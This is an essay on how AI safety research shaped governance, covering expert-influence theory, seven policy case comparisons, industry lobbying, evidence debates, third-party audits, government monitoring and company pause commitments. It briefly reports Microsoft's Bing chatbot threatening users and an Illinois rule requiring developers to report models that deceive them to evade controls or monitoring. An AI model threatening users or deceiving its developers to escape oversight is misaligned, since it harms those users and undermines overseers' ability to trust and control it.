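Before 2023, governments and companies mostly adopted proposals that served aims they already had. In the clearest cases, members of the research community also worked for the government or company that adopted the idea. Expertise, good contacts and an early start helped, but the community often failed even when it had them. Lobbying, thin evidence and unsolved technical problems also held it back, though none of these explains every case.

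### Five conditions for expert influence

Political scientists studied how experts persuade governments long before anyone asked this about AI. One case study from 1992 describes how specialists got services onto the agenda of world trade talks, although governments had thought it risky to open up trade in services. According to another, American arms-control experts persuaded other governments to accept the thinking behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

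Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed two decades of such research and drew up a table of the circumstances in which experts seemed most persuasive. She condensed it from another scholar's summary of earlier studies and did not test it herself. In 2020 Belfield took five conditions from the table:

- An uncertain and salient issue. The problem is new or complex and politicians care about it, so they look for people who understand it.
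- Access. The experts can reach the people who decide, and can predict what everyone else involved will do.
- Fit. Respected figures describe the problem, and the experts' aims suit the institutions that would have to act.
- Stage. The experts shape the debate at the start or work on technical details, instead of trying to overturn a decision or change broad political beliefs.
- Coalition. The experts have professional standing, and they are more united and surer of their aims than their opponents.

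Belfield thought all five favoured the AI community. For example, researchers had measured how often AI systems made mistakes or showed bias, so officials had figures to work with. He expected the community's opportunity to shrink as the subject became less new and more political, but not to disappear, partly because new AI capabilities would keep creating policy problems.

This conclusion can't explain why some proposals did better than others, because Belfield assessed his broadly defined AI community as a whole. If all five conditions held for everyone in it, they also held for those whose proposals failed.

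Belfield also changed the condition on fit from natural systems to technical ones. The studies behind Cross's table found experts more persuasive about natural systems, such as the environment, than about social ones. AI is technical, but the harm a recruitment tool does depends heavily on how employers use it, so research on pollution policy may be a poor guide.

Cross doubted that more uncertainty gives experts more influence. She argued that uncertainty is normal in international politics, and that it gives experts an opening without ensuring anyone follows their advice. She put more weight on cohesion, which depends on how a profession selects and trains its members, how often they meet, and whether they share norms and a culture. She offered this as a hypothesis for later researchers to test.

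The safety community was cohesive in that sense, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn that a close community can rely too heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members may come to think alike. Yet Muehlhauser had found that members disagreed about what governments should do. Cross expected strong social ties to help experts overcome such disagreements, but by the end of 2022 the community had not agreed on a list of requests.

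### Four further explanations

Belfield's conditions say little about what the adopter wanted or what the proposal would cost. Four further explanations fill that gap.

A government or company may adopt an idea because the idea serves its existing interests. Cross suggested, for instance, that governments are more likely to consult security experts when threats suddenly increase. An idea may also succeed because it costs industry so little that nobody strongly opposes it. Cross expected experts to have more trouble persuading governments when a policy change was expensive.

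Ready-to-use text saves officials work and shows them exactly what they would be agreeing to. Members of the community may also hold important posts themselves. Cross pointed out that experts often work inside governments, where they can easily reach decision-makers.

These explanations overlap. A government that already wants export controls will tend to hire people who have written about them, so hiring a former researcher may reflect the government's existing interests as well as influence its decisions.

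### Seven cases compared

The table gives rough judgements of how all nine conditions apply to seven proposals. Four had reached at least level three, a draft rule, by the end of 2022, and three had not. The table leaves out statements that required no action, such as the sentence about non-aligned artificial general intelligence in Britain's AI strategy, because governments could agree to them while giving up almost nothing.

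| Condition | Training from human feedback | US chip controls | Staged release of GPT-2 | EU duties for general-purpose AI | EU outside checks on general-purpose AI | Ban on autonomous weapons | Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level by end of 2022 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Refused | 1 | No known adopter |
| Uncertain and salient issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Access to decision-makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
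| Fit with data and norms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Early or technical stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cohesive, credible coalition | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Served the adopter's interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | No |
| Low cost to industry | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Text or method ready to use | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
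| Community's own people in post | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |

Neither the uncertainty of an issue nor an early start distinguishes the proposals that were taken up from those that weren't. The team behind the Windfall Clause started very early, because it wanted companies to commit before any of them had made the profits in question. Access doesn't distinguish the proposals well either, since that team had contacts at OpenAI. A united coalition helped less than Cross's hypothesis would suggest, at least at OpenAI, which delayed GPT-2's release even though many academics thought it was exaggerating the danger.

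The clearest difference is that the proposals taken up served the interests of those who had to adopt them. Training with human feedback gave OpenAI a product that customers preferred, and chip controls helped American security officials keep a lead over China. The weapons ban would have required military powers to give up weapons they might want, and the Windfall Clause would have required a company's owners to give up part of their possible profits.

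This explanation is easy to fit after the fact, though, because an observer can almost always find an interest that an adopted proposal served. A fair test needs evidence of that interest from before the decision. Such evidence exists for the chip controls, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for a lead over China in chips 19 months before the rule came out. The evidence is weaker for the EU's duties on general-purpose AI, because the governments disagreed about what they wanted.

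With two exceptions, the proposals that were taken up also had members of the AI safety community working at the institutions that could adopt them, and the others did not. The Council of the EU agreed to duties for general-purpose AI with no known member of that community on its staff, and the Windfall Clause was not taken up despite its link to OpenAI.

Low cost made it easier for companies to adopt ideas voluntarily, but governments can impose heavy costs on industry when they think security is at stake. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of policies, uses the chip controls as an example. It notes that the controls affected chip factories and foreign toolmakers not named in the rule, and that chipmakers lobbied to adjust the rule's thresholds. The government went ahead with the controls despite these effects and the lobbying.

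Supplying lawmakers with draft text did not guarantee that they would adopt a proposal. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute gave the EU draft articles that would place duties on developers and require outside checks. The Council accepted only the duties, and wrote them mostly in its own words.

That pair of requests is more informative than most of the table because one organisation made both, in the same paper and to the same officials. Outside checks would have cost companies more and given them less control over the result. They also fitted poorly with the rest of the law, since the Commission's draft let providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do their own assessments. To require outside checks, the Council would have had to treat the developer of a language model more strictly than a company selling software to screen job applicants.

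Several former CSET staff worked in the White House, but officials adopted only the part of CSET's advice on chips that helped them keep the largest possible lead, which was the controls on equipment. Either having former staff in government was not enough to get the rest adopted, or those staff had changed their minds by then.

A proposal's chances also depend on how many people or institutions can block it. Political scientists call them veto players. In an appendix, Belfield applied the idea to American military AI. He suggested that company managers and the government had thought they needed only each other's agreement, and so were unprepared when employees objected. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, every member government was a veto player. The chip controls needed only one government's agreement, and its president could overrule the departments that had doubts.

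Seven hand-picked cases can't prove any of these explanations. If all nine conditions were irrelevant and a coin toss had decided every yes and no, a given condition would have about a 6% chance (8 in 128) of matching the outcome in at least six of the seven cases. The chance that at least one of the nine would match that well is about 44%.

The real comparison is weaker than the coin-toss example because anyone who fills in the table already knows the outcomes, and deciding what counts as "partly" takes a lot of judgement. The cases are also not independent, since two are about OpenAI's own practices and two come from the same EU negotiation. Proposals that disappeared without a debate are missing because they left too little evidence to judge.

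### Industry influence

Companies had reasons to oppose many of the community's proposals, and they had more money and staff than the community did. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences policy in a way that puts its own interests above the public's. Lobbying for a good law is not regulatory capture, nor is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, investigated the risk of capture in the United States through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from ten think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. These were the four kinds of influence that interviewees most often identified as important:

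| Kind of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer the debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials directly, including at dinners and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information about AI systems or release only what suits them | 9 |

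Most interviewees worried that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although this is what people in AI debates usually mean by regulatory capture. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

Wei and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through referrals and did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. They also showed interviewees a list of possible kinds of influence, so the counts partly reflect which items people recognised. The interviewees disagreed about what the public interest required and named 14 different goals for AI regulation between them, which makes it hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest.

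The study's findings also may not hold for the years before 2023. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry having hired 85% of the 2023 total. Researchers who wrote proposals in 2020 therefore faced a much smaller lobbying effort than the one the interviewees described.

Agenda-setting is the kind of influence closest to what happened in the EU. Wei and colleagues' examples include a company that persuades officials to regulate its customers or suppliers instead of itself. Google made a similar argument in 2022, but it was defending an approach the Commission had already chosen.

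Companies may have had more effect earlier, through their many seats on the Commission's expert group. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the stage before officials draft a law may be the most important. The Future of Life Institute set up in Brussels only after the Commission had published its draft, so it had to argue against a structure that others had helped design.

Industry influence helps explain why the Council rejected outside checks and postponed the details of developers' duties. It can't explain why the weapons ban failed, since governments themselves didn't want to rule out such weapons, or why the American government imposed chip controls that some of the country's most valuable companies opposed.

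### Rules that needed unsolved problems solved

Some proposals would have required companies to do things that nobody knew how to do. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared laws and official documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. They found that many rules depended on methods that were unreliable or did not exist.

The problem was already visible before 2023. On 4 October 2022, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which Americans "should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems". Reuel and colleagues point out that even in 2024 nobody could test a model thoroughly enough to show that it was harmless, and that language models still made things up. The blueprint was non-binding, so no official had to decide which systems failed to meet its standard.

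The chip controls were much easier to put into practice. An exporter can find out how powerful a chip is or what kind of factory a machine is for, and an official can refuse a licence without knowing how to make AI safe.

Testing for dangerous capabilities was much harder. A regulator in 2022 could have ordered companies to run such tests, but for many risks no test existed, and for others researchers disagreed about what the results meant. With a register of large training runs, the government would have had to trust companies to report themselves because, as Reuel and colleagues note, there was no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. Researchers had proposed chips that could report or limit their own use, but these ideas needed more work.

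Governments often adopted rules despite gaps in the technical methods for meeting them. In 2021 China issued rules requiring recommendation services to prevent the spread of "negative information", and in 2022 it required services that generate synthetic media to protect personal information. Reuel and colleagues found that developers could steer a model's output only imperfectly, and that attackers could get language models to reveal personal data. The EU now expects providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, although researchers have not agreed on a definition of fairness.

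Unsolved problems didn't reliably stop a proposal from becoming law, but they made the law harder to apply and gave companies a fair argument for delay. Late technical standards had both effects on the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. By contrast, when OpenAI's researchers offered training from human feedback, the method already worked, and the company could measure the improvement before deciding whether to use it.

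### The demand for evidence

Researchers who wrote about AI systems that nobody had built could not show that those systems had caused harm, so officials could reasonably ask why they should act on a prediction. The argument about how much evidence to require became much more prominent in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

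In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that officials can demand too much of it before acting. They think the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which helped to reassure engineers who should have heeded warnings. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, but the company never published a report explaining why.

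Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do, from process regulation, which governs how it does it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

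Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". A prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues complain that five of them had company ties that it did not list. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. But Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as an ally of industry.

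Tobacco is a poor comparison for AI policy before 2023. By 1964 the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies were disputing evidence of deaths that had already happened. In 2021 there was no comparable evidence that AI might cause a catastrophe, so an official could doubt the danger without ignoring data or taking money from anyone.

There were good reasons for caution in those years. OpenAI had warned about misuse of GPT-2, but people found little of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check an estimate against. Even the safety community's largest funder often could not tell whether a policy would do good or harm. A law based on the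 wrong advice might also have been hard to repeal.

Officials also had no good way to find out what AI researchers as a whole believed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the field still has no means of forming a scientific consensus on policy. Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to begin building one, using lessons from the UN's climate panel, and rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. An official in 2021 who received conflicting advice from safety researchers, ethics researchers and companies therefore had to decide whom to believe.

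This defence of caution is strongest for substantive rules, such as limits on which systems companies could build. It is weaker for measures that would have collected information. Casper and colleagues consider the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, but Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration and disclosure rules could burden research and favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

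Governments' demand for evidence also does not explain which proposals they chose. If that demand had been the main obstacle, they should have adopted process rules more readily than substantive ones. But the Council rejected outside checks on general-purpose AI, while the United States imposed some of the most substantive restrictions in the record on chip exports. American officials could not prove that the controls would slow China down or that a lead in AI would matter as much as they expected. They acted on a forecast because they thought waiting would be more dangerous. The safety community made the same argument for acting early on other risks.

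Governments were slow to adopt even the measures that would have given them better evidence. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to report serious incidents.

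## Would the same policies have come without this research?

Governments would probably have regulated AI even if nobody had studied existential risk. China did so for its own reasons, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act when few politicians had heard of that risk. The research seems to have mattered more for how governments and companies dealt with the most powerful models after ChatGPT. Two proposals from before 2023, for outside audits of AI developers and for government monitoring of AI, have since partly become law or practice. The safety community contributed to both, but no public record shows that officials took either idea from the original paper.

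### Governments that acted anyway

China is the nearest thing to a comparison group, because it regulated AI early and, as far as is known, fears of human extinction had little influence on its rules. At the end of 2021, it issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must not use the algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Services that can sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

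China published draft rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, in January 2022. It issued the final version late that year, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Companies must label media that might mislead people, and must tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they alter.

After ChatGPT's release, China added rules for generative AI, and a later technical standard called for companies to check their training data and test their models' output. Western safety researchers recommend similar tests, but the Chinese tests mainly look for content that the government forbids. A government that wants to control chatbot output has an obvious reason to require such tests.

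China is an imperfect comparison. A Chinese standards institute wrote in 2018 that AI systems which might threaten humanity needed regulation, so the idea was known there. The Chinese government also controls the media far more tightly than Western governments do, so its readiness to regulate algorithms is weak evidence of what the US Congress would have done.

China's early rules also dealt with content, prices and consent. They did not require companies to report large training runs or test for dangerous capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose AI. Both cases suggest that governments would have regulated AI even without the safety community, but paid less attention to the most powerful models.

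ChatGPT probably did more than any paper to change that. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes its release as the opening of a policy window, a period when politicians are unusually willing to act. Safety researchers can claim a little of the credit, since some of them had developed a method that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, doubted that two years of campaigning had achieved much. He thought it might have made strong safety laws by 2028 hardly more likely. He argued that on many paths to dangerous AI, moderate harms would come first and alarm politicians anyway. Meanwhile, the campaign had created a well-funded opposition, and its advocates had lost some credibility. For example, they had left some officials with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI might help people make pathogens, and later evidence suggested that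 the current risk was limited.

Leicht had written that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in danger, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. But California and New York passed AI safety laws later that year, and Illinois followed in 2026. Although these laws are much weaker than the comprehensive legislation Leicht had in mind, they make his assessment look somewhat too gloomy.

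### What was ready when attention came

People who credit the community with more influence argue that when politicians suddenly want to act, they have to choose from the ideas already available. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Biden's order required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and Britain founded an institute to test advanced models.

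The best evidence for this view is the contrast between the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the executive order the same administration issued a year later. The Blueprint, published in October 2022, was mostly about discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. The order's rules for the most powerful models were much closer to what safety researchers wanted. Not all of the difference came from researchers, because officials had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

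Members of the AI alignment community disagreed about how well they had prepared. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant credited 20 years of groundwork with making extinction from AI a respectable concern. Another, from the Center for AI Safety, had seen the surge of interest coming in 2022 and switched from technical research to writing introductions to the subject, holding back one finished paper until GPT-4 came out so that more people would notice the paper.

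A third participant, who worked at an AI company, had expected the community's requests to grow gradually as more people came to agree with it. The sudden change surprised this person, who wished the community had prepared more "huge asks". That admission is more convincing than the praise, because people rarely gain anything by saying they were unprepared.

The AI safety community was more successful at spreading its concerns than at getting what it asked for. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) writes that officials in the United States, Britain, the EU and, to a lesser extent, Japan had voiced concerns that began in the community. He also notes that the 2023 letter calling for a pause did nothing to slow AI development.

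### Third-party audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) covered outside audits as well as the incident sharing described earlier. Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, including trade secrets and customers' personal data. An independent auditor could examine that information under secure conditions and report whether the company's claims were true.

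The idea was not new. Brundage and colleagues pointed to audits in finance and aviation, and to recent research on how AI companies could audit themselves. They recommended that a coalition set up a task force to study how to run and pay for audits, but they did not ask for a law. Six years later, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settled many of the questions they had left open.

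| Question | The 2020 report | The Illinois law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Not settled | Those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who does the audit? | A government body, several agencies, private experts or the company itself | A qualified third party with no financial interest in the company |
| What does the auditor check? | Claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness | Compliance with the law's safety rules, including the company's own safety framework |
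| Who pays? | Companies, taxpayers or others | The company, which can't make payment depend on the result |
| What can the public see? | Possibly the results | A summary and an edited copy of the report |
| How often? | Not settled | Every year from 2028 |

The closest documented link between the two is Miles Brundage. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that wants every leading AI developer to undergo outside audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch in January 2026. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) defines such audits partly as checking developers' safety and security claims, which was also the central idea of the 2020 report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the approach in more detail. Brundage and Girish Sastry worked on both that paper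 and the 2020 report.

AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The endorsement shows that the lead author of the 2020 report supported the law, but not that he or the report inspired it.

The wording of the audit clause suggests a different source. The Californian AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In both texts, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them, and the lead auditor must sign the results. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was a sponsor of the Californian bill. The audit requirement can therefore be traced to the safety community with some confidence, but only as far back as 2024.

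Legislators also had other models. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that they based the bill on the 2025 laws in California and New York. But those laws, as enacted, don't require outside audits. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the American law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois bill's audit requirement as significant and new. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

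Similar rules had also appeared outside AI safety. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring yearly bias audits of some hiring software, which reflected the concerns of AI ethics researchers. Someone would surely have suggested audits for AI developers even without the 2020 report.

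Industry preferences explain the Illinois bill better than they explain its audit requirement. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists urged legislators to help create a common national standard through state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110–0. But several technology trade groups objected to the audits, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards.

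The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said legislators kept the audits after finding that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do them. The safety community may have helped by developing ways to test AI systems and training people to do the testing. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had written that established techniques for auditing AI did not exist. Didech didn't name the firms, so this contribution is plausible but undocumented.

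The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. If a company promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditors will have almost nothing to check.

### Government monitoring

The second proposal came from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wanted governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems, and to keep measuring as the technology changed. Governments already tracked inflation and road traffic in this way, but they mostly learned about AI by calling occasional meetings of experts.

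Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small projects, such as checking who was missing from AI datasets or holding competitions to measure progress in robotics. Some of their other suggestions look much like later policies.

| Suggestion in 2021 | Later measure | Known link |
|---|---|---|
| Watch who uses large amounts of computing power, as an early warning of powerful new systems | Biden's 2023 order, which made companies report their largest training runs | Resemblance only |
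| Test AI systems and build up expertise inside government | British and American AI safety institutes, announced in November 2023 | Personal contact in Britain, and an existing testing agency in the United States |
| Keep a national record of harm caused by AI | Incident reporting in the EU, California, New York and Illinois | Resemblance only |

The personal contact was Matt Clifford, whom Whittlestone and Clark thanked for discussing or commenting on their drafts. In 2023, as the prime minister's representative, he helped prepare the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain announced its institute around the time of the summit, building on an existing government taskforce (Hawes and Hall, 2023, *After the Summit*). Clifford knew about the proposal two years before the institute opened, but he also knew many people in AI who could have given him the same idea, and no published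 account credits the paper.

In the United States, government testing of AI began before Whittlestone and Clark's paper. In 2019, NIST, which later housed the US AI Safety Institute, examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy varied between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark cited this as an example of what they wanted governments to do. NIST would have been an obvious choice to run AI testing even if they had never written about it.

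The later reporting duties also went well beyond what the paper proposed. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they wanted governments to rely on what an ordinary customer could find out and were not asking for privileged access to companies' information. Biden's order made companies hand over information that no customer could get. The Illinois law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

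The law's computing threshold is a better clue to its origins. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and the Illinois law uses the same threshold. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the definitions in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical. The threshold therefore remained in use after the order it came from had ended. It connects the state laws to federal policy in 2023, but evidence connecting that policy to the 2021 paper is missing.

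One rule in the Illinois law is a much clearer sign of the safety community's influence. It requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. California's law has a similar rule. Alignment researchers had worried about deceptive AI for years, and ordinary consumer-protection law would have given legislators no reason to mention it.

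The law also fills a gap in the EU's 2021 draft rules on incidents. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state must send legislators a yearly report with anonymised information about such incidents. But many incidents won't count. The theft of a model, for example, is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that, without better monitoring, new AI systems would surprise politicians and lead to hurried laws. ChatGPT caused that kind of surprise about 15 months later. Governments had done little in the meantime to adopt the proposal, which suggests that the paper alone couldn't get their attention. *The Closing Window* (2026) was still calling on governments to require reports on AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

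### Promises to pause

Company safety frameworks are the policies least likely to have existed without the community. A framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before its precautions were ready.

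OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. This idea seems unlikely to have come from elsewhere, because customers weren't asking for it and a pause could cost a company a great deal of money.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the commitment in close races, when companies are most tempted to take risks and a promise to pause would matter most.

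The Illinois law would not have prevented this. From 2028, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, which had been voluntary. But they can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, and they still decide when, if ever, they would pause.

### The charge of distraction

Critics also argue that the community's influence came at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. They forcefully criticised the Bletchley summit for this, because it concentrated on longer-term risks from the most advanced models. Hawes and Hall quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, which reported that many people found the summit's focus "overly narrow". They thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had encouraged that focus, because such companies had a record of playing down known harms and resisting rules to address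 them.

The guest list made this worse. The organisers invited governments, large AI companies and some research institutions, but few human rights groups. Groups that weren't invited couldn't object if the others left out their concerns. Hawes and Hall found the complaint about the guest list harder to answer than the one about the agenda.

Hawes and Hall replied to the main charge by arguing that governments had no other forum ready for working together on long-term risks, while they were already discussing present harms in several. Work on present harms was slow for separate political reasons, and Hawes and Hall saw no obvious sign that the summit had held it back. The summit's declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, although it did little about them. Two days before the summit, Biden issued an executive order that covered civil rights and AI's effects on workers, as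 well as the most powerful models.

The charge also assumes that British officials would otherwise have done more about present harms. In March 2023, more than two months before it announced the summit, the government published its plan for regulating AI. Under the plan, existing regulators would apply general principles, which the government decided not to give legal force at first.
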